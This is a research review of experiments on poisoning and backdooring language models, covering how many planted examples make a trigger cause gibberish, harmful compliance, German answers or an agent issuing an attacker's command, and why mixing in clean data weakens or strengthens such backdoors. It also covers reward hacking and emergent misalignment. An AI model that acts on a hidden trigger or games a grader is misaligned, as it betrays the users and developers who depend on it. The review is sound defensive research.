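Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data, and they ran each setup with three random seeds. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) by more than 50.

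The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after processing similar numbers of planted documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

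Extra clean text could still weaken the backdoor somewhat without the main comparison showing it. The larger models had more clean text, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and twice the usual text partly check for this, because they vary the clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The backdoor worked in those runs too, but they cover only the two smallest sizes. Perplexity also rose so far above the threshold that a somewhat weaker backdoor would still have counted as a success.

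In an experiment that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate versions. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the planted share between 0.1 and 5 per cent, success depended on the number of planted examples the model had processed. They also started from three different points in the original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary text. With the learning rate held equal, all three versions acquired the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of planted examples, so a fourfold difference in the amount of earlier clean text had no visible effect.

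### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning an existing model, as the developer in the opening example is doing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Each run lasted one epoch, with a batch size of 32. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of planted examples.

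The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, in which n is the total number of examples and m is the number of planted ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

By this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 planted examples in a set of 1,000, 32 in a set of 10,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. The number needed grows very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The exact figures are less reliable than the trend. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, and their formula for a similar experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 to 37 planted examples for 80 per cent success, although they describe those runs as needing 50 to 90.

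In the Llama experiment, the clean data that grew a hundredfold were ordinary harmless instructions. The number of refusals always matched the number of planted examples, so planted answers made up half of the examples with harmful requests, even when they were a tiny fraction of the whole set. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data hardly dilute this backdoor, but it can't show what would happen if a developer kept 50 planted examples and added thousands of refusals.

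The GPT-3.5 experiment comes closer to that test. The planted examples were questions with a trigger and an answer in German. All the other examples were contrastive, with no trigger in the question and an answer in English. The backdoor reached a success rate above 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the full set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Many of these data points rest on one or two runs, but they suggest that even closely related clean data do little to dilute a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that such data made a backdoor stronger in some cases.

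The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In sets of 1,000 examples, the number of planted examples needed to pass 80 per cent rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest setting. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" only for a given model, behaviour and training method.

Clean data also mattered in some runs where the researchers didn't shuffle the examples. Twenty planted examples could leave a backdoor in Llama when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end, after the harmless instructions. When the planted examples came last, fewer were needed in a run of 1,000 examples than in one of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that training on the harmless instructions changes the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. The number of planted examples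 is a better guide when they are spread through the run, as they probably would be in a real dataset.

### Updates that contain a planted example

In the Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues filled 10, 25 or 50 per cent of a batch with planted examples. Somewhat unexpectedly, the model needed more planted examples in total when they were packed more densely. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so about 1,000 planted examples would affect ten updates at 10 per cent but only two at 50 per cent.

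Souly and colleagues guess that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data to learn the behaviour. This is plausible, because each update averages over its whole batch. Five hundred planted examples in one batch mostly push the weights in the same direction, and the weights change only once. If the examples are spread over several batches, each update can work on what the previous one left unlearned. Optimisers also often rescale their updates, so five times as many planted examples in a batch need not move the weights five times as far. The researchers left the guess for others to test, and note that an attacker's examples would rarely be dense enough for the effect to matter in pretraining.

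Fine-tuning sets are small enough for it to matter. Suppose a developer shuffles n examples, m of them planted, and trains for one epoch in batches of b. The expected number of updates that contain at least one planted example is approximately

(n ÷ b) × [1 − (1 − m ÷ n)^b]

The first part is the number of updates, and the part in square brackets is the chance that a given batch contains a planted example. For 50 planted examples and batches of 32, this gives:

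| Examples in total | Planted share | Updates | Updates with a planted example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 31 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 313 | 46 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 3,125 | 50 |

The share falls a hundredfold between the first row and the last, but the number of updates that teach the behaviour doubles. If learning depends on the number of separate updates, adding clean data could slightly strengthen the planted examples' effect by spreading them out. This benefit soon stops growing, because 50 examples can appear in at most 50 updates.

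The same arithmetic helps to explain why the count matters so much. In a batch of 32, each planted example supplies one thirty-second of the average that determines the update, so fifty of them supply 50 ÷ 32, or about 1.6 updates' worth of training, in every row of the table. Adding clean examples adds more updates but doesn't reduce this contribution, as long as the learning rate stays the same. The extra updates weaken the planted behaviour only if they reverse some of the changes that the planted examples made to the weights.

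### What a larger model learns from the same examples

Before the 2025 study, the best evidence on scale concerned the size of the model. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2 per cent) were planted. Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour from the same data. After five epochs, this trend was statistically significant for answering harmful questions and for political bias, but not for a backdoor in computer code (p = 0.13).

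One family of models, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest model may have been unusually susceptible, in which case the larger ones weren't especially robust. Since the size of the training set never changed, a higher share always meant a higher count, so we can't tell from this study which of them mattered. The study does support the suspicion that larger models made up for some of the dilution in Souly and colleagues' main pretraining runs by learning more from each planted document.

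A later test varied model size while keeping both the number and the share of planted examples fixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were planted. They then gave every model clean further training to turn it into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue an attacker's command. They tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if any attempt produced the command. With one trigger, the backdoor succeeded on 13 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 52 per cent in the middle one and 93 per cent in the largest. With a rarer trigger, the figures were 2, 4 and 10.5 per cent. The success rates for a single attempt were lower.

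The experiment also shows that the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to all backdoors. Using the rarer trigger and the largest model, Hu and colleagues reduced the planted data to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the text. This was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues had needed, but the backdoor was very weak. The agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent in a run with 200 times as many planted documents. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single run.

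Souly and colleagues had acknowledged that they tested only simple behaviours and had not established whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the realistic further training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues changed both conditions at once, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the harder behaviour or the further training raised the number of planted documents needed. Their result also isn't evidence that share matters more than count, because both fell together when they planted fewer documents in a corpus of the same size.

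### The same copies in a larger corpus

The clearest evidence that share matters as well as number comes from experiments on memorisation. In their *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Together, the insertions made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller set and 0.016 per cent of the larger one. For a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger set on nearly every test. They conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, and recommend diluting sensitive material with more data.

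This conflicts with the finding that adding clean data hardly weakens backdoors, particularly since no clean text contradicts an invented biography. The distance between copies may explain the conflict. A text that occurs 16 times appears about once every 6 billion tokens on average in the smaller corpus and once every 31 billion in the larger one, so the model has about five times as much training in which to forget one copy before it reaches the next. Forgetting clearly matters here, since the models lost the texts that appeared only early in training.

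The planted documents were much closer together in most of the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues. With 250 documents, the average distance was about 24 million tokens in the smallest training set and about 1 billion in the largest. Copies of most of the *Hubble* texts were farther apart. With 64 copies, the average distance was 1.6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and 7.8 billion in the larger, and with 256 copies, the maximum, it was 0.4 billion and 2 billion. A behaviour may depend on the number of examples as long as the model is trained on new ones faster than it forgets the old ones, and start to depend on their share of the data when it isn't. If so, 250 documents might not be enough in a corpus of tens of trillions of tokens, where they would be more than 40 billion tokens apart.

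The tasks also differ in what the model has to learn. To recite a biography, it must predict a particular sequence of names and dates, whereas the gibberish backdoor requires only a link between one phrase and a drastic change in the output. Wei and colleagues also used graded measures, which can detect a slight weakening that a pass/fail threshold would miss. They found that the 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter one, so in a comparison where models and corpora grow together, the larger models' better memorisation would hide some of the dilution. A useful experiment would insert both biographies and a backdoor into the same models and vary the amount of clean text more than fivefold.

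### Mixtures of right and wrong answers

In the backdoor experiments, a trigger marks when the planted behaviour applies. Bad data can also lack any such cue, as when some answers in a set of medical questions are wrong. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. They kept each training set at 6,000 examples and looked for emergent misalignment.

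Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice (1,500 examples) contained subtle errors. With computer code, it appeared only when 75 per cent of the examples (4,500) had security flaws, and even then it was mild. A set with 5 per cent bad answers had 300 of them, several times as many as the GPT-3.5 backdoor needed, but produced no misalignment that the test could detect.

But the bad examples had already changed the model at 5 per cent. The researchers found increased activity in an internal feature that they associate with toxic characters. Amplifying this feature can make the original GPT-4o misaligned. The misalignment score came from 44 prompts and a strict grader, and it stayed at zero until the change was large enough to affect the answers. The thresholds of 25 and 75 per cent may therefore depend as much on the test as on the training data. The researchers don't regard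 25 per cent as a safe limit, because far smaller shares of bad data have altered models in other poisoning studies.

These results look like an effect of share, but because the sets were a fixed size, the count changed too. Perhaps 1,500 wrong answers about health would have caused the same misalignment with no correct ones mixed in. The number certainly matters to some extent, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment DeepSeek-V3.1 became detectably misaligned only after more than 1,000 examples, even though all of them were bad.

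Researchers could separate the effect of number from that of share by training one model on 1,500 wrong answers about health, another on the same answers plus 4,500 correct ones about health, and a third on the same wrong answers plus 4,500 examples of an unrelated task. If the correct answers reduce the misalignment but the unrelated examples don't, then it depends on the share of wrong answers among similar questions, not their share of all the data. Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data make this likely but don't establish it.

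### Damage to general quality

Planted data can also make a model worse at everything else. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size, trained for equally long, and calculated how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text:

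damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The damage rose approximately as a power of the share of planted tokens:

damage ≈ C × share^a

Doubling the share of bad data doubles the damage if the exponent a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The fitted values of a and C changed with model size and training length, so no single rule converts a share of bad data into a loss of quality.

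The simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. It assumes that a small planted share moves the model's weights away from their best values by a distance proportional to the share. The loss on clean text is lowest, and therefore flat, at those values, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance. Cutting the planted data to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth dependence on the share leads to this result, yet the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers. They suspect that the clean data constrain the weights poorly in some directions, and that a little planted data can push the model a long way in those directions. Applying their mathematics to real language models depends on assumptions they have not yet confirmed.

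The amount of training was fixed for each size of model, so count and share again rose together. But there is good reason to expect general quality to follow the share, because it is measured as an average over all kinds of clean text, and clean training examples directly improve that average. A backdoor barely changes the average if its trigger never occurs in the text. In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, a planted share of 0.1 per cent gave the largest model a backdoor that worked on up to 93 per cent of prompts. Before its further training, that size of model scored 58.5 per cent on a set of general tests with the planted data and 58.3 per cent without them, so a developer who checked only for a loss of quality would have missed the backdoor.

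### Why a rare trigger meets little opposition

A calculation with the training loss shows when clean examples should work against planted ones. Suppose that a fraction s of the answers to some kind of question are bad, and that nothing in the questions shows which answer to expect. If the model gives the bad answer with probability p, its average loss is

loss = −[s × ln p + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

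The training loss is lowest when p, the model's probability of giving the bad answer, equals s, the share of bad answers in the data. If 5 per cent of the answers are bad, the model that fits the data best gives the bad answer 5 per cent of the time, whether the set contains 50 bad answers or 5,000. Adding good answers to questions of the same kind lowers s, and so lowers the value of p that fits the data best.

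Suppose that every bad answer follows a trigger that occurs nowhere else. Then s is 1 among prompts with the trigger, and the best-fitting model always gives the bad answer to them. Adding 99,000 examples without the trigger leaves s at 1 for those prompts. The result in both cases depends on the share of bad answers among prompts that the model can't distinguish, which may be very different from their share of the whole training set.

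A simplified model that Halder and colleagues solve exactly behaves similarly. Each training example in the model carries information about only one feature of the data, and a share ε of the examples are planted. When there are few examples per feature, most features have no planted example, but those that do have too little clean data to outweigh it. If a planted example then shifts its feature by an amount t, roughly a fraction ε of the features are wrong by t, and the average squared error is about ε × t². When every feature has plenty of clean data, the planted examples instead shift all the features by about ε × t, and the average squared error is only about ε² × t². At a planted share of 0.1 per cent, the error is about a thousand times larger when clean data are scarce. A rare trigger is like a feature with no clean data, however large the rest of the corpus is.

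Even when nothing opposes the backdoor, the model learns it gradually. The calculation with s gives the probability that training moves the model towards. How close the model gets depends on the number of planted examples, the number of updates they are spread over and the learning rate. This is why the number of planted examples needed can stay at 50 to 90 while the clean data grow a hundredfold, and why a lower learning rate increases that number. It could also explain why Hu and colleagues had little success with their rarer trigger despite using far more documents. Their tests placed that trigger inside an unrelated task, and the agent had to produce a complete command after further training had taught it a new format.

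Clean examples do weaken a backdoor somewhat, because the model uses many of the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger. Before the model has learned to recognise the trigger, training it to refuse one harmful request makes it more likely to refuse them all. Once the backdoor is well trained, clean examples affect it much less. Souly and colleagues trained one Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them planted. It complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93 per cent of those with a similar but wrong phrase.

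On this account, backdoors with a rare trigger should depend mostly on the number of planted examples, while wrong answers given without any cue, and the loss of general quality, should depend mostly on their share of the data. Emergent misalignment probably depends on both. Few other examples directly oppose the memorisation of a rare text either, but the memory fades between copies, so a larger corpus still weakens it. The developer's 99,000 added good examples would have made uncued bad advice much rarer if they answered the same kinds of question, but would have done little about a backdoor. Directly opposing a backdoor would take examples that pair the trigger with good answers, and the developer doesn't know the trigger.

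## When does harmless data strengthen a planted behaviour instead of weakening it?

Adding clean examples to a fine-tuning set can weaken a planted behaviour, leave it much as it was or, as Clarke and colleagues found, strengthen it. In several of their experiments, planted examples had little or no effect alone, but produced a backdoor once the researchers mixed them with clean examples of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after the claim in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

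### Number lists that teach German

Their main experiment, with the number lists and the user name Michael, relies on subliminal learning, in which one copy of a model picks up a trait from another by training on outputs that have no visible connection with the trait. The teacher, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, wrote the lists. The researchers kept only correctly formatted lists of 5 to 10 whole numbers and discarded any that contained a number with strong cultural associations, such as 13, 88 or 666. The student, a second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists and never answered in German.

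The researchers then added clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. With 100,000 clean lists in the mixture, the student answered 72 per cent of Michael's prompts in German and none of anyone else's. In a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, clean lists raised the rate for Michael's prompts from 0 to 98.7 per cent.

The extra updates don't explain this. A student trained on the 5,000 planted lists alone for 8,210 updates, as many as the largest mixture needed, never answered in German. One trained on 100,000 planted lists for about as many updates answered in German at most 4 per cent of the time. The student also learned the behaviour without repetition. After a single pass over 50,000 planted and a million clean lists, with about the same number of updates, it answered in German 84 per cent of the time.

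In another version, the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the planted share. The student answered in German most often, 58.7 per cent of the time, when 30 per cent of the lists were planted, and never when all were clean or all were planted. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 36.7 per cent at that share and peaked when 35 per cent were planted, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. But in both sets the rate rose and then fell as the planted share grew, so an attacker who controlled all 30,000 lists would have done better to make most of them clean.

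### Bird names, reward hacking and a digit classifier

Subliminal learning normally requires teacher and student to start from the same model, so it might be a special case. To check, Clarke and colleagues ran an experiment without a teacher. In the planted examples, Michael asked for the name of a bird and the answer was an obsolete name from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*. In the clean examples, James or Alice asked the same thing and the answer was a name from the book that is still in use. The researchers then asked general questions, such as how many states the US has, and used a judge model to classify whether each answer seemed to come from the 19th century.

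With 600 planted examples alone, at most 10 per cent of the answers to Michael showed the planted behaviour. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9 per cent in Qwen and 77.3 per cent in Gemma. A control run with Gemma used the same total number of examples and updates but only 100 planted examples, and reached 7.7 per cent.

The judge was lenient. One of the researchers reread 220 answers it had counted in other Gemma runs, and 55.5 per cent showed a coherent 19th-century character. If that proportion held here, Gemma's rate would be about 43 per cent instead of 77. Many of the other answers contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the backdoor is real even if the percentages overstate it.

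The experiment on reward hacking planted a harmful behaviour, in which the model satisfies the stated measure of success without properly doing the task. In one example, a user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and promises a higher score for a higher proportion of technical terms, and the answer is a string of keywords. Each planted example had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that gave passing the grading script as the only goal. The clean examples were Qwen's own answers to other tasks, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

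Every run in this experiment used 970 examples and the same number of updates. When all 970 were planted, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the grading prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When only 194 were planted, the rate was 15.7 per cent under the grading prompt but stayed at 4.5 per cent under the ordinary prompt. A fifth of the planted examples did more harm than the full set. The rates after training come from each run's worst epoch, which inflates them slightly, but a model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4 per cent by the same method, so the inflation is much too small to explain the difference.

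The last experiment used a small image classifier that recognises handwritten digits. The planted examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled as 7s. The trained classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this rate to 60.5 per cent. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent.

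The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without clean data. So the planted examples alone taught the classifier to respond to the patch, and the clean ones changed how far that response extended. The German experiment also tests how far a behaviour extends, since the student learned from number lists and the researchers tested it in conversation.

### What the clean and planted examples must be like

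Clean examples strengthened the backdoor most when they closely resembled the planted ones. In the German experiment, the rate fell from 33.6 per cent to 0 when general instructions from Alpaca, a common training set, replaced all the clean number lists. When they replaced half the lists, it fell to 28.4 or 10.4 per cent, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. General instructions also had no effect in the bird experiment. There, the modern names of the birds in the planted examples strengthened the backdoor most, with a rate of 74.3 per cent in Gemma, compared with 32.0 per cent for other names from Audubon's book.

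Reward hacking was a partial exception. Under the grading prompt, the rate of misaligned answers was 9.7 per cent with Alpaca as the clean data, 8.8 per cent with coding instructions and 6.0 per cent with mathematics problems, compared with 6.7 per cent with no clean data. The planted tasks were short requests for things like poems and functions. Alpaca contains similar requests, so it may have supplied some of the contrast.

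When the researchers removed the trigger names from all the German examples, the rate fell to 0 in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90 per cent. The student also needed enough planted examples, as these results with 100,000 clean lists show.

| Planted lists | German answers to Michael at the end of training (%) |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0 |
| 500 | 18.0 |
| 650 | 32.7 |
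| 1,500 | 70.0 |
| 5,000 | 72.0 |

The minimum of about 500 planted lists applies to batches of 128. With 500 planted lists and batches of 16, 32 or 64, the student never answered in German, although these runs had more updates and spread the planted lists over more of them. This counts against the idea that planted examples always work better when they are spread over more updates. Clarke and colleagues point out that the backdoor began to appear at around one planted list per batch. One per batch can't be a strict minimum, because 1,500 planted lists among 400,000 clean ones still produced a strong backdoor with an average of 0.48 per batch. But too much clean data could weaken even this kind of backdoor. With 500 planted lists, the backdoor's highest rates in two runs were 10 and 24 per cent with 25,000 clean lists, and 0 and 2 per cent with 200,000.

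### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression on two features, the task and the trigger. In the German experiment, the task is continuing a list of numbers and the trigger is the name Michael. Every planted example has both features and the trait, whose full strength we can set to 1. Clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait.

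Let T be the part of the trait that the fitted regression assigns to the task, and G the part that it assigns to the trigger. With n_p planted and n_c clean examples, fitting means choosing T and G to make this sum as small as possible:

n_p × (1 − T − G)² + q × n_c × T² + a × T² + c × G²

The first term is the error on the planted examples and the second is the error on the clean ones. The number *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The last two terms penalise moving away from the original model, which has the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the trigger, all without the trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*. The task shapes the whole exchange while the trigger is a single name, so a smaller change to the model can attach the trait to the task.

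At the minimum, the derivative of the sum with respect to each of T and G is zero, which gives two equations:

n_p × (1 − T − G) = (a + q × n_c) × T

n_p × (1 − T − G) = c × G

The left-hand sides are the same, so T = c × G ÷ (a + q × n_c). Dividing the second equation by n_p and rearranging gives 1 = G + T + c × G ÷ n_p. Putting the expression for T into this equation leaves only G:

1 = G × [1 + c ÷ n_p + c ÷ (a + q × n_c)]

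A conversational prompt contains no list of numbers, so only G affects the answer. Clarke and colleagues call this quantity L, the fraction of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 ÷ [1 + c ÷ n_p + c ÷ (a + q × n_c)]

For illustration, they choose a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 planted examples, the formula gives these results:

| Clean examples | Similarity (q) | Assigned to the task (T) | Assigned to the trigger (L) |
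|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Without clean data, the regression fits the planted examples well by attributing nearly all of the trait to the task, which has no effect in conversation. Matching clean examples contain the task without the trait, so that solution no longer fits well and the regression attributes the trait to the trigger instead. Unrelated examples don't change how it divides the trait between task and trigger. Most of the shift towards the trigger comes from the first few thousand clean examples. This may be why Souly and colleagues saw no strengthening as they enlarged their training sets, since even the smallest set already contained contrastive examples.

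The formula also implies a minimum number of planted examples. However much clean data the developer adds, L can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 planted examples but only 0.06 for 100. If the total number of examples is fixed and a is negligible, L is highest at a planted share of √q ÷ (1 + √q). The peak at 30 per cent in the German experiment would need a q of about 0.18. For the bird names, the best shares were 15 per cent or less, which would need a q of about 0.03 or lower. That seems too low, because the planted and clean requests had the same wording apart from the name.

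Measurements inside two Qwen students support the general idea. The researchers compared each student's internal activity with the original model's and measured how far it had moved in the direction of answering in German. An explicit instruction to answer in German moves the original model by 736 units. A student trained on 100,000 planted lists alone had moved 100 units towards German on prompts from Michael and 51 on prompts from other users, so it had a tendency towards German with everyone, but one too weak to affect its answers. A student trained on 5,000 planted and 100,000 clean lists had moved 600 units on prompts from Michael and hardly at all on prompts from other users.

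Some results don't fit the regression, which predicts that planted examples alone will never raise the trait above 3 per cent, however many there are. Gemma reached 26 per cent with 50,000 planted lists and no clean ones, and 100 per cent with 200,000. Planted lists also worked without clean data when the researchers added Michael's name only after the teacher had written them. With 30,000 such lists, Qwen answered Michael in German 28 to 70 per cent of the time.

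The formula also implies that adding more of both kinds of example always strengthens the backdoor. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, however, 4,743 planted and 95,257 clean lists gave a rate of 70 per cent, while 150,000 of each gave 26 per cent. The regression also ignores batches and the optimiser. When the researchers replaced their usual optimiser, AdamW, with a simpler method that doesn't rescale updates, Gemma never answered in German. They call the regression a simplified hypothesis, which seems right, because it is better at explaining why contrast matters than at predicting how much data a backdoor needs.

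### Competing cues in rats and children

Psychologists have found similar competition in animals. In 1968, Robert Rescorla exposed two groups of rats to the same number of tones followed by electric shocks. One group also heard tones without shocks, and the more of these the rats heard, the less they froze when a tone played. Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013) point out in *Error and expectation in language learning* that counting pairings can't explain this, because both groups experienced the same number. Rats that heard many tones at random learned to associate the shocks with the experimental chamber instead.

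The opposite effect, called blocking, occurs when an animal already has a reliable cue. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts a shock, and a light then accompanies the tone, the rat learns little about the light.

Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that accounts for both findings:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Using the total was new, and according to *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020), it made the rule effectively identical to one that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had developed for adaptive machines.

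Suppose the task has a learning rate of 0.2 and the name Michael a rate of 0.01, because the task is more prominent. If they always occur together with German, their strengths grow until they add up to 1. The task then has 0.95 and the name 0.05, and learning stops because there is no error left. One clean example, which presents the task without German, reduces the task's strength to 0.76. At the next planted example the two cues add up to only 0.81, so the name can gain strength again. As clean and planted examples continue to alternate, the task's strength falls towards 0 and the name's rises towards 1.

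In this rule the name eventually takes over completely, because nothing pulls its strength back to zero. *Keeping it simple* (2020) notes that such models approach the best statistical fit when given large amounts of data in random order. Clarke and colleagues' regression, by contrast, includes a penalty, so a few planted examples can't produce a strong backdoor.

Ramscar and colleagues used the same kind of learning to explain how children stop saying "mouses". Most English plurals end in "-s", so seeing several of something becomes a cue for that ending, and a child who sees some mice expects to hear "mouses". Hearing "mice" instead weakens the general cue's influence in this case and strengthens the link between mice in particular and the word "mice". This provides a mechanism for statistical pre-emption.

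Their model also predicts, more surprisingly, that exposure to regular plurals such as "rats" should make "mouses" more common early in learning but less common later. To test this, the researchers gave children a memory task with items that have regular plurals. Afterwards, four-year-olds made more errors like "mouses" and six-year-olds made fewer. Neither entrenchment nor pre-emption, as usually defined, would count "rats" as evidence about "mouse", because a child who hears "rats" hears neither "mouse" nor a competitor to it. Similarly, in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, examples that never mention Michael change how the model responds to him.

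Ramscar and Yarlett (2007), in *Linguistic Self-Correction in the Absence of Feedback*, reported that children improved on irregular plurals by producing the wrong forms, with nobody correcting them. Artificial networks can also overgeneralise temporarily. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026), a network learned a general pattern with some exceptions whose correct value was 0.8. Its predictions for the exceptions reached about 0.65, fell to 0.43 as the network applied the general pattern to them too, and then rose towards 0.8.

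The evidence that children learn mainly from errors is mixed. *Of Mouses and Mans* (Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari, 2024) compared three- and four-year-olds who heard the correct plural after attempting it with others who heard it beforehand. Making the error first was never better, and sometimes it didn't help at all. However, this tests learning from one's own spoken mistakes, and the theory also covers silent expectations. A strong error-driven theory predicts that children learn less predictable words earlier, but *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found that Spanish-speaking children didn't reliably do so after controlling for word frequency. The study measured predictability with models trained on adult text, though, which may be a poor guide to what a two-year-old expects.

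### When clean data weakens a trait

Ordinary subliminal learning has no trigger, so clean data can't shift the trait onto one. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues in which a trait almost disappeared when a teacher model without the trait generated 25 per cent of the training data. The regression can't explain why such a trait appears in conversation at all, because it assumes that conversational prompts contain nothing from the number task.

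Older work on backdoors also seemed to show that clean data protects against them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. Their simulated attacker added the word "SUDO" to some prompts and marked the more harmful answer to each as better.

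Planting 0.5 per cent of the choices, or 212 conversations, was enough to mislead the reward model. On prompts with the trigger, it scored the safer answer higher only 44 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent. But the backdoor survived into the final language model only when about 5 per cent of the choices, or roughly 2,100 conversations, were planted. Clarke and colleagues list this as a case of clean data weakening an attack. The evidence for that is limited, because Rando and Tramèr kept the dataset the same size, so a smaller share also meant fewer planted conversations. Fewer were enough when they trained for more epochs, which suggests that the amount of training on the planted conversations also mattered.

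An experiment by Clarke and colleagues separates the two effects of clean data more clearly. They trained Qwen on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger, and 19 to 25 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to between 3.4 and 6.4 per cent, about the same as before training. They then added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to only the 1,500 bad examples and mixed them with the same instructions. Under that prompt, 49 to 54 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 5.4 per cent without it.

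A meaningless tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", also worked as a trigger, giving 39 to 44 per cent bad answers with 6,000 bad examples. The trigger therefore doesn't have to be an instruction to be evil, which might produce some bad answers from any model. The model learned the bad behaviour without any help, so the clean data only had to remove it from ordinary prompts, and unrelated data was enough for that.

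### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can also use a trigger deliberately, to stop an unwanted behaviour from appearing in response to ordinary prompts. Two papers introduced this method, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. The developer trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

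Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three training sets, including one of insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow tasks.

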